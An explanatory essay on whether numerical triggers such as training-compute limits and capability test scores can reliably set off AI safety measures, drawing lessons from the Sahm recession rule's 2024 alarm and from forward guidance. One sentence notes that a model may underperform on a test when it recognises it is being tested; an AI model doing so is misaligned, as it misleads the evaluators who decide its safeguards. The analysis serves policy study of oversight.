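# Whether numerical capability thresholds can reliably trigger AI safety measures when the measurement is unstable

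## How a numerical trigger works and how its measurement can go wrong

A numerical trigger is a rule that requires an action when a measured quantity crosses a stated value. Such rules are common outside AI. A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when temperature or pressure passes a set point, and banking supervisors watch the ratio of credit to national output for signs that banks should build up capital. Since 2023, AI companies and lawmakers have tied safety measures, such as tighter security around a model or a pause in training, to the amount of computation that went into the model, its test scores, or the speed at which AI research advances.

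A numerical trigger is attractive because people set the rule before money and deadlines can influence their judgement. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a threshold set in advance makes this harder. The rule still depends on a measurement, and many of the measurements available in AI change for reasons that have little to do with danger.

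### The parts of a trigger

The *target condition* is the state of the world the rule is meant to detect. The *indicator* is the quantity that someone measures in its place, and the *trigger threshold* is the value of the indicator at which a safety measure is required. A complete rule also names that safety measure and the person or body that decides whether the indicator has reached the threshold.

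Developers can be precise about one part of a numerical trigger and vague about the rest. The codebook of *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety frameworks, therefore records three parts separately: what result counts as crossing the threshold, how the developer runs the test, and what the developer must do after a given result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that an earlier policy of the AI company Anthropic had a fairly exact numerical threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, but no account of how the company would measure it. The policy's other capability thresholds had no numbers.

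The main example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, shows why a trigger needs an indicator. The target condition is that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky specifies that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. The direct test would give such people the model and compare their success rate with that of a control group without it. Nobody can run that test, because it would involve making and releasing the weapon. Testers can instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless proxy or, far more often, questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the real task. Each substitution makes the indicator easier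 to measure but less closely related to the target condition.

The easy questions are also only a *rule-out test*. A model that fails them would be of little use as a weapons adviser, but passing them doesn't show that a model would be useful.

In company frameworks, it is mostly the company that decides. Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that under its 2026 policy Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact from its risk reports, and that those reports receive independent review only under narrow conditions.

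### If-then commitments and the kinds of threshold

In AI safety, such a rule is usually called an *if-then commitment*. If a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term Frontier AI Safety Frameworks for documents in which developers describe how they will manage severe risks from their most advanced models. If-then commitments form the core of these documents. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

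The Carnegie Endowment essay presents the format as a compromise that offers early protections to people who expect dangerous capabilities soon, while asking people who expect them late or never to accept little beyond some testing. Karnofsky, who had helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, later described a further aim in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He hoped that a company that had publicly called a model unsafe without certain protections would try very hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment.

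A single commitment often depends on two measurements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes them in its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first asks whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then asks whether the remaining risk permits release. An error at either step can make the commitment fail.

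A numerical trigger can be a threshold for risk, capability or training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model). Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk.

A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. Engineers can work with such figures because they have long records of failures. AI developers have no comparable record, and Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

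A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do. It leaves out much that affects risk, such as how many people would want to misuse the model and how well society could respond, but testers can at least examine the model. A *compute threshold* is an even less direct measure of risk. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can count operations, and can forecast the count before training starts, but the count indicates very little about how dangerous the model is. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones.

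Koessler and colleagues conclude that compute should serve as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safety measures, with risk estimates helping to decide where the capability thresholds go. They would not base a decision on a risk threshold alone while the estimates remain so unreliable. That seems right, but it makes safety measures depend mainly on capability thresholds, most of which are written in words. A developer makes such a threshold numerical by picking a test and a pass mark to represent the written description. A few companies define their thresholds directly by test scores. According to Bengio and colleagues' overview, xAI sets its thresholds on public benchmarks (standardised tests) for dangerous capabilities, and Magic, another developer, also uses benchmark scores.

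### What "reliable" means

A reliable trigger fires whenever the target condition holds, and only then. It fires early enough for the safety measure to help, and different competent evaluators get the same result when they apply it.

A *false alarm* occurs when a trigger fires without the target condition, and a *missed trigger* occurs when the condition is present but the trigger does not fire. For thresholds that decide which companies face an audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) weighs the burden of unnecessary audits against the danger of companies escaping scrutiny, and expects different stakeholders to tolerate different amounts of each.

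A trigger needs to fire early because protections take a long time to build. If it fires on the day a model becomes dangerous, and the developer then needs a year to secure the model against theft, the model is left unsecured for that year. If-then commitments can include a buffer by requiring protections to be in place when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near.

Testers can easily disagree about what an AI model can do, because their results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and computing budget they use to bring out the model's full ability. A model that looks harmless to one team may show the dangerous capability to another team that prompts it better. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies tend to rely on internal proprietary tests. Outsiders therefore often cannot compare their own results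 with a company's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's pre-set capability levels turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not establish whether they had passed it. It applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, and conceded that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. An ambiguous trigger can therefore still lead a cautious developer to apply safeguards, but it gives competitors and governments little reason to follow.

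### How an indicator becomes unstable

*Noise* is error that varies at random from one reading to the next. Anthropic has tested how much its models help people plan biological weapons, with a pre-registered threshold of a factor of 2. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples are small and the results lack confidence intervals, so both the rise towards 2 and the later dip could be due to chance.

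*Drift* is a lasting change in the indicator, or in its relation to the target condition, that does not come from the target condition itself. With compute thresholds, the relation changes because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. A threshold that once covered every dangerous model therefore gradually misses some, even though the operations are counted as accurately as before.

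*Confounding* occurs when something other than the target condition changes the indicator. For example, a model's score on a set of chemistry questions may rise because the questions and answers leaked into its training data and the model is reciting the answers.

*Re-estimation* changes an earlier value because someone has revised the data or the method of calculation. Statistical offices routinely re-estimate national output, so a trigger tied to economic growth can fire on a first estimate that the office withdraws a year later.

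A test is *saturated* when the strongest models all do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anterola and colleagues exclude one set of long-form questions on biological threats as a main indicator because it is saturated. Saturation is a particular problem for rule-out tests, which are informative only while some models still fail them.

*Gaming* differs from all of these because someone has a stake in the result. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly mitigations or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company cited the resulting incentive not to declare as a reason for rewriting the policy. This establishes a motive but doesn't show that anyone acted on it. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a statistical regularity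 tends to break down once people use it for control. A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, for instance because it behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### False alarms, misses and drift in numbers

In an invented example, the target condition holds whenever an indicator's true value is 100 or more, and the trigger threshold is also 100. Measurement noise scatters the readings around the true value in a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard error of 5, so about two thirds of them fall within 5 points of the true value.

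A model with a true value of 95 should not set off a trigger set at 100, but it will if its reading is at least 5 points too high. Five points is one standard error, so if readings are normally distributed, this model has a false-alarm rate of 16%. By symmetry, a dangerous model with a true value of 105 reads below 100 in 16% of cases, and the trigger misses it.

As long as the measurement stays the same, moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Suppose a regulator finds the misses intolerable and lowers the threshold to 92. The trigger now misses the model at 105 only if its reading is more than 13 points too low, or 2.6 standard errors, which happens about 0.5% of the time. But the harmless model at 95 is now above the threshold and sets off the trigger unless its reading is more than 3 points too low, so its false-alarm rate rises to about 73%.

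Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but raises more false alarms, and how bad that tradeoff is depends partly on how rare dangerous models are. Suppose that of 100 models, 90 are harmless with a true value of 95 and 10 are dangerous with a true value of 105. With the threshold at 100, the regulator can expect about 14 false alarms and 8 correct ones. Lowering it to 92 catches practically all 10 dangerous models but also flags about 65 harmless ones, so about 87% of the alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to more tests, but developers are unlikely to accept it if an alarm pauses training.

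If the line is returned to 100 and the indicator drifts upwards by 5 points, say because the graders have grown more lenient, the model at 95 scores 100 on average. Half its readings then reach the line, so the false-alarm rate is 50%. Misses at 105 drop to about 2%, so the drift could be mistaken for deliberate caution. A downward drift of the same size would leave half of the models at 105 undetected.

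The obvious remedy for an uncertain reading is to take several and average them. Write each reading as

reading = true value + drift + noise.

Averaging largely cancels the noise, which is positive in some readings and negative in others. The average of *n* independent readings has a standard error of 5/√*n*. With four readings, the standard error is 2.5, and without drift both error rates at the original line fall from 16% to about 2%. Averaging does not reduce the drift, which has the same sign and size in every reading. With a drift of 5, the false-alarm rate for the model at 95 is 50% no matter how many readings are averaged.

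If the drift is slightly larger, repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. With a drift of 6 points, the same model scores 101 on average. A single reading then gives a false alarm 58% of the time, and an average of 25 readings gives one 84% of the time, because averaging leaves less noise to push the result back under the threshold. It also matters whether the readings are independent. If testers ask a model the same questions 25 times, any peculiarity of those questions affects all 25 scores and acts like drift.

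Detecting drift requires comparing the indicator with something that does not drift with it, such as a known reference or a second indicator of a different kind. If the drift cannot be removed, the threshold can include a margin for it, like the margin engineers leave between a reactor's set point and its safety limit. Requiring a high reading to persist filters out noise, much as averaging does, but it does not filter out drift, which can also keep readings high.

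## The Sahm rule and the unemployment signal of 2024

The Sahm rule is a numerical trigger for detecting US recessions. It averages several months of unemployment data to reduce noise and compares the result with recent levels, so slow drift hardly affects it. In July 2024 it still gave what now looks like a false alarm, at least partly because more people had started looking for work.

### The formula and its purpose

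The indicator is the three-month average of the national unemployment rate minus the lowest such average of the previous twelve months. If ū(*t*) is the average for the three months ending in month *t*, then

S(*t*) = ū(*t*) − min[ū(*t*−1), …, ū(*t*−12)],

and the rule fires when S(*t*) is at least 0.5 percentage points.

The target condition is that a recession has begun. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, officially confirms this months later. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) puts the average delay at 6.3 months for the six recessions since the committee began work in 1978. The delay in 2008 was 11 months. The committee waits to avoid major revisions to its dates.

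Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wanted households to get money sooner than that. Her 2019 policy proposal, *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, called for the government to pay every adult a lump sum as soon as the indicator reached 0.5. The first round would cost 0.7% of national output, and a second would follow a year later only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 percentage points. Before any recession, Congress would decide how large the payments would be and how to deliver them. This would save time, because the tax authority had estimated in 2008 that it needed 60 days just to program its systems once the law was final.

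A trigger based on the level of unemployment would be simpler, but the normal level changes over the decades. If it rose from 4% to 6%, a trigger set at 6% would fire in ordinary times. Sahm therefore used the change in unemployment. Even a drift of 2 points over twenty years adds only about 0.1 points in any twelve months, well short of the indicator's threshold.

Sahm preferred unemployment to output growth because output figures arrive late, are often revised, and fluctuate so much that officials would have to wait for two or three weak quarters. Unemployment figures appear at the start of the following month and are fairly stable. According to the notes to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, the official data series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the rate only once a year, when new seasonal adjustments can alter the figures for recent years.

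### The record since 1959

Sahm tested the rule on the figures that policymakers had at the time. It triggered early in every recession since 1970. In the last six recessions before her study, it triggered on average within three months of the start.

The rule's record is worse over a longer period. Atkinson's *Rising unemployment does not mean recession is inevitable*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also uses the figures as first published. It finds two false alarms, in November 1959 and November 1976, and two near misses, in October 1967 and July 2003. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, find no errors between January 1960 and December 2022. In their results, the rule detects all nine recessions, on average 2.1 months after they start. The paper uses revised and unrounded data, which probably explains why the 1976 false alarm doesn't appear.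 A trigger's record can therefore look better in revised data than in the data officials had when they needed to act.

The threshold was also chosen partly with hindsight. Michaillat and Saez explain that 0.5 is the lowest value that avoids false alarms in the data since 1960, so its clean record over those years partly reflects how it was chosen. No single threshold works once the data from before the Second World War are included. The indicator reached 4 points in 1934 without a new recession but peaked at only 1.5 points in the recession of 1990, so any threshold high enough to avoid the 1934 false alarm would have missed the 1990 recession.

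More than a year before the alarm of 2024, Sahm wrote in a blog post, *The Sahm rule*, that her rule might fail. She called it an "empirical regularity" and not a law of nature. Output had fallen for two quarters in a row in 2022 without a recession, which had not happened since the Second World War. She thought the aftermath of the pandemic could also make unemployment rise by half a point and then stop rising, without a recession.

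### What happened in July 2024

On 2 August 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that unemployment had risen from 4.1% in June to 4.3% in July. The average for May, June and July was 4.13%, and the lowest three-month average of the previous twelve months was 3.60%, so the indicator was 0.53, up from 0.43 a month earlier. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that the main American share indices fell by 1.5% to 2.4% that day, and that Sahm did not believe the economy was in recession.

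Sahm's doubts were about the cause of the rise. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force, meaning everyone who works or is looking for work, that has no job. It rises when workers lose their jobs, but also when people outside the labour force start looking for work and do not find it at once. In June, 6.811 million people were unemployed in a labour force of 168.009 million, or 4.05%. Another 420,000 people joined the labour force in July. If all of them had still been looking for work at the time of the survey, the rate would have risen to 4.29% without anyone losing a job. Some of them will have found work immediately, and other people will have lost jobs, so the calculation only shows how large the effect of new job seekers can be.

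Sahm gave two reasons for the unusual number of job seekers: recent immigration, and the return of workers who had dropped out during the labour shortages after the pandemic. Hetzner (2024), in *Wall Street is worrying about the ‘Sahm Rule,’ which predicts recessions*, reports that she had written a few days before the alarm that the rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labour market for these reasons. Confino (2024), in *Top economist*, cites Congressional Budget Office figures that put net immigration at 2.6 million people in 2022 and 3.3 million in 2023. Layoffs had stayed at roughly 1.5 to 1.6 million a month all year. The rule does not distinguish between unemployment raised by new job seekers and unemployment raised by a recession. Sahm argued that the first comes down again once the number of jobs catches up, whereas in a recession falling demand leads to further job losses.

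Sahm acknowledged in her 2019 proposal that people entering or leaving the labour market might distort the signal, but she dismissed the worry because the rule had worked so well at the start of past recessions. The labour force had not grown this fast for these reasons in any of those recessions.

Estimates of how much of the rise came from new job seekers are rough. RSM's *Why the labor market is stronger than the unemployment rate indicates*, a consultancy analysis, calculates that without the growth in labour supply the rate in August 2024 would have been 4.0% instead of 4.2%. That difference is about a quarter of the full 0.8-point rise from the 2023 low of 3.4%. Voronoi's *Does the Sahm Rule Point to a U.S. Recession?* (2024), a data graphic that barely explains its method, attributes half of the indicator's increase to unemployed entrants. Either correction could have kept the indicator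 below its threshold, since the reading of 0.53 was barely above it. But both leave at least half of the increase unexplained.

This is confounding, which is hard to remove here because the unemployment rate was measured correctly. More people were looking for work without success. Measures of AI progress have a similar weakness, including the one behind Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of AI progress, because progress can speed up for reasons other than AI systems doing the research.

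### How economists judged the alarm

Atkinson compared 2024 with the earlier times the indicator had reached or nearly reached 0.5. In every real recession, output growth over two quarters was close to zero or negative by the time the indicator reached 0.5, while in the false alarms and near misses output kept growing at a solid pace. New claims for unemployment insurance rose markedly in the recessions and stayed roughly flat in the other episodes. Household wealth grew slowly or shrank in the recessions and grew healthily in the others. On all three measures, 2024 resembled the false alarms.

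Job growth, the obvious check, would have been misleading. Employment was still growing in the first months of the recessions of 1970 and 1974, because many women were entering the labour force, and it shrank in 1959 and 2003, when there was no recession. Output figures are delayed and revised, so Atkinson repeated the comparison for the episodes since 1969 using only the output data and forecasts available at the time. In the recessions, output growth had already slowed to 1% or less, or forecasters expected it to, whereas in 2024 they expected about 2%.

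The comparison is persuasive, but it rests on only four false alarms and near misses, and anyone who looks through enough economic series afterwards will find some that separate four episodes from the rest. The other indicators also give little advance warning. Atkinson himself notes that by the time they turn bad, a recession has probably already begun.

The labour market also showed real weakness. Employers added only 114,000 jobs in July. Sahm denied that a recession had started, but she spoke of a "really serious softening" and thought the Federal Reserve should already have cut interest rates. Michaillat points out that industrial production shrank between September 2023 and January 2024 and again between June and November 2024. Employ America, a research group that studies the labour market, agreed that the country was not in recession but saw falling hiring as a serious risk. It argued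 for a rate cut in September whether or not a recession had begun, and the Federal Reserve cut rates by half a point that month.

Whether the alarm was false depends on what the rule was meant to detect. The rule failed as a detector of recessions. NBER's chronology, in a copy from August 2026, still lists February 2020 as the most recent peak of the economy, so its committee has declared no recession since the pandemic. That copy dates from two years after the July 2024 reading, and the committee has never taken more than 11 months to announce a recession. The reading was reasonable as a sign that the labour market was weakening and might need lower interest rates. The rate cuts may even have helped to prevent a recession, in which case the danger was greater than the outcome suggests, but one episode cannot show whether they did.

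Sahm originally proposed the rule as a trigger for automatic payments. Had Congress adopted them, a first round at 0.7% of output would have cost roughly $200 billion in 2024, while output was growing. Paying in stages would have limited the cost of the error, because the second round required a further rise in unemployment that did not come close to happening.

### Rounding at the threshold

The July alarm also depended on rounding. The official Sahm indicator uses the unemployment rate published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is rounded to one decimal place. *Thinking About the Sahm Rule…* (TBPInvictus, 2024) shows that the June 2024 rate was 4.05% before rounding and was published as 4.1%. Michaillat and Saez recalculated the indicator from unrounded rates and got 0.49 for July instead of 0.53. By that calculation, the rule would not have been triggered until August, when the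 indicator reached 0.54.

Rounding to one decimal can shift a monthly unemployment rate by up to 0.05 percentage points, and a three-month average by the same amount. Because the indicator is the difference between two such averages, it can be off by as much as 0.1 points, a fifth of the threshold, if one average is too high and the other too low. Errors that large are rare because the monthly rounding errors usually cancel in part, but the error of 0.04 points in July 2024 was enough to move the reading across the threshold.

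Using unrounded figures removes this error and has no drawback. But as Atkinson remarks, the labour market is fundamentally much the same at 0.49 as at 0.51. Michaillat and Saez partly address this problem by dating the start of a recession to whichever of the two months around the crossing has the reading closer to the threshold. They therefore date the 2024 signal to July, even though the unrounded indicator crossed the threshold in August, and a change of 0.01 or 0.02 in the July reading would not affect the date. A rule that triggers payments on the day of the crossing has no such tolerance unless someone designs it in.

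### Adding job vacancies

Michaillat and Saez tried to make the indicator less noisy by adding job vacancies. In a normal recession employers withdraw vacancies while unemployment rises. The authors calculate a vacancy indicator in the same manner as Sahm's, as the fall in the three-month average vacancy rate from its highest value in the past twelve months. Their combined indicator is the smaller of the two:

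*x*(*t*) = min[rise in unemployment, fall in vacancies].

The combined indicator is high only if unemployment has risen and vacancies have fallen. In June 2003, for example, the unemployment indicator reached 0.5 without a recession, but vacancies had fallen much less, so the combined indicator stayed at about 0.3. Because such blips are smaller in the combined indicator, the rule can use a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The combined indicator rises more slowly than either of its parts, but the lower threshold more than offsets this, so the rule detects recessions an average of 0.8 months after they start, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) applies both rules to Japanese data and also finds fewer false alarms when vacancies are included.

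The design should also help with confounding, because a wave of new job seekers raises unemployment but gives employers no reason to withdraw vacancies. In 2024, however, vacancies were falling anyway from exceptional post-pandemic highs. Michaillat and Saez observed that their vacancy indicator had begun to rise in 2022 and peaked in 2023, too early to be a useful recession signal. The return of vacancies to normal probably coincided with the growth in labour supply, so both parts of the indicator rose for reasons other than a recession. The combined indicator crossed 0.3 in the spring of 2024 and stood at 0.54 in August.

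The authors did not treat the crossing as proof of a recession. They added an upper threshold of 0.8, the highest value that would still have caught every recession since 1960. Below 0.3 their rule gives no sign of a recession, and above 0.8 it treats one as certain. Between the two they assume that the true boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere, which gives a probability of

*p* = (*x* − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3).

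For August 2024 this is (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 48%.

A probability is more informative than an alarm because it shows that a reading just past the threshold does not make a recession certain. But this probability depends heavily on the historical period used. If the data go back to 1929, the upper threshold must be lowered to 0.6 to detect the 1937 recession, and the same August reading gives a probability of 80%. Employ America objects to the method itself. Every historical reading of 0.3 or more belonged to a recession, which implies a probability of 100% at 0.3, but the formula gives zero. Recessions have also often begun before the indicator reached 0.3, so the true probability below that level cannot be zero either. The group adds that the United States has had only 11 recessions since the Second World War, too few to support a credible statistical rule in a changing economy.

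Michaillat's later work supports that last criticism. He generated 95,832 indicators by smoothing and combining unemployment and vacancy data in different ways. Of these, 1,521 yielded a rule that detected every recession from 1929 to 2021 without a false alarm. He then chose among the perfect rules using only the data available before each new episode. The rule he would have used from 1995 onwards detected the recessions of 2001, 2008 and 2020, and its recession probability reached 100% before the NBER announced each one. It also reached 100% in July 2024. When Michaillat added the 2024 slowdown to the data, only 1,028 of the 1,521 rules were still perfect, which means that about a third failed in the next episode after a flawless record of more than ninety years.

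The rules that had given the earliest warnings in past data did worst when he tested them on later episodes, largely because of 2024. Designers of recession rules usually look for early warnings. His preferred method now selects the rule that reaches certainty earliest, and in an October 2026 version of the paper that rule puts the probability of recession in August 2026 at zero. It is too early to know whether it will do better than the rules it replaced.

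### Thresholds that open a review

Sahm's proposal also described a less automatic version of her trigger. Congress would decide in advance who should receive money and how much, then vote on whether to send the payments once the indicator reached 0.5. In August 2024, such a vote would have let lawmakers consider that layoffs were flat and the labour force was growing. But a vote can be slow or can fail for political reasons. Sahm preferred automatic payments partly because Congress had let the last broad stimulus of the Great Recession expire in early 2013, when unemployment was still 2.7 points above its pre-recession level.

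Central banks had tried a threshold of this less automatic kind a few years before her proposal. Under *forward guidance*, a central bank tells the public how it expects to set interest rates. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve announced that it would keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that expected inflation did not rise too far above its 2% goal. In August 2013 the Bank of England made a similar promise with a threshold of 7%, but reserved the right to abandon it if inflation or financial stability became a concern. Both banks stressed that reaching the threshold would only lead them to reconsider their rate, and would not by itself lead to a rise.

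Unemployment then fell much faster than either bank had expected. The British rate was 7.8% when the Bank of England announced its threshold, and the Bank did not expect it to reach 7% before 2016. It had fallen to 7.1% by the three months to November 2013 and was below 7% early in 2014. The Federal Reserve had expected the US rate to reach 6.5% around the middle of 2015, but it was below that level by April 2014.

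The fall in unemployment did not mean that either economy was ready for higher interest rates. The central banks were using unemployment to gauge spare capacity, which is how much an economy can still grow before inflation picks up. British firms were hiring many people, but output per worker hardly grew and wages remained weak. In the United States, unemployment fell partly because some people had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. The reverse happened in 2024, when people joining the labour force pushed the unemployment rate up.

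An automatic rule would have raised interest rates in 2014. The Bank of England instead replaced its unemployment threshold with a broader assessment of spare capacity that February, and the Federal Reserve dropped its own threshold in March. The Federal Reserve first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%, and the Bank of England waited until November 2017.

The review let both banks avoid raising rates when their indicator proved misleading, but it also meant that the threshold committed them to very little. They kept their promise not to raise rates before unemployment reached the threshold. After that, they were free to do nothing, and a bank that wanted to avoid an unpopular rate rise would have been as free to wait as one with good economic reasons.

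## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Training compute is a steadier indicator than the unemployment rate because a developer can usually count it to within about 30% and no statistical office revises the figure a year later. Its main weakness is that the capability a given amount of compute produces changes over time. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States chose it anyway, mainly because a developer knows the number before there is a model to test.

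### How developers count it

Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine its output. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token in the training data, the computer makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. With *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is roughly

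*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

A developer can also start from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip and *U* the share of that speed the chips actually reach. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

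The two methods agree fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, reports that they differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% apart. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

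### Why lawmakers chose it

Larger training runs have consistently produced more capable models, a pattern researchers call *scaling laws*. Most other measures that track capability require a finished model, but training compute is known much earlier because developers have to reserve thousands of chips and plan the run in detail. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has a high-confidence figure by the last two weeks before the main training run, which typically lasts two to six months. A regulator could therefore have months to prepare before anyone can test the model. This notice has limited value for judging risk, since nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

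Outsiders can also partly check the compute figure, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, even without seeing the model or its data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff, rather than university groups.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet the threshold, even if training has not started. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

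A provider can rebut the presumption by submitting benchmark results, actual or forecast, that show its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a capable model harmless, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so the law has procedures for correcting both false alarms and missed triggers. The central banks were free to do nothing when unemployment reached their thresholds in 2014, but the AI Act's measures apply unless the Commission agrees to lift them, so delay does not favour the company.

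A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, a status that brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. This number comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not from the act. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold within three months because several of the small models it had based the first figure on were non-commercial research projects.

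In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. Developers of models above it had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when the order was issued. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before there was much record of how it worked in practice.

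California revived the 10^26-operation threshold in its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, which counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other major modifications. Developers above the threshold must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26, and Illinois has followed with its own frontier AI law.

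The European threshold is still 10^25, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A regulation amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, which it can do by *delegated act*, a faster route than new legislation. According to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, the Commission planned to brief member states on an update.

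### Better algorithms

If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that once took 10^25 operations takes 10^25 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. After three years, it takes about 3.7 × 10^23 operations if efficiency improves threefold each year, and about 4.6 × 10^22 if it improves sixfold.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which is an improvement of 2.8 times a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months. That corresponds to anything between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year, and the difference compounds:

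| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

These figures measure how well a model predicts text, and they mostly predate the training methods behind today's reasoning models. Better evidence is hard to get. Erben and colleagues point out that experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A legislator could not write a yearly reduction in the compute threshold into the law and expect it to match actual progress.

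Even so, the drift is much larger than the counting error. At a threefold improvement per year, algorithms gain 30%, the whole error margin that the Commission allows, in about three months.

### Gains that the count misses or underrates

Developers used to get most of their improvements from *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They now also use a good deal of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from such later techniques, although larger pre-training runs still help. Computation used for reinforcement learning counts towards the legal total, but it makes that total a less reliable indicator of capability because an operation used for reinforcement learning can add more capability than one used for further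 pre-training.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier the same year. OpenAI has not published either figure. If Epoch is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to GPT-5, the more capable model.

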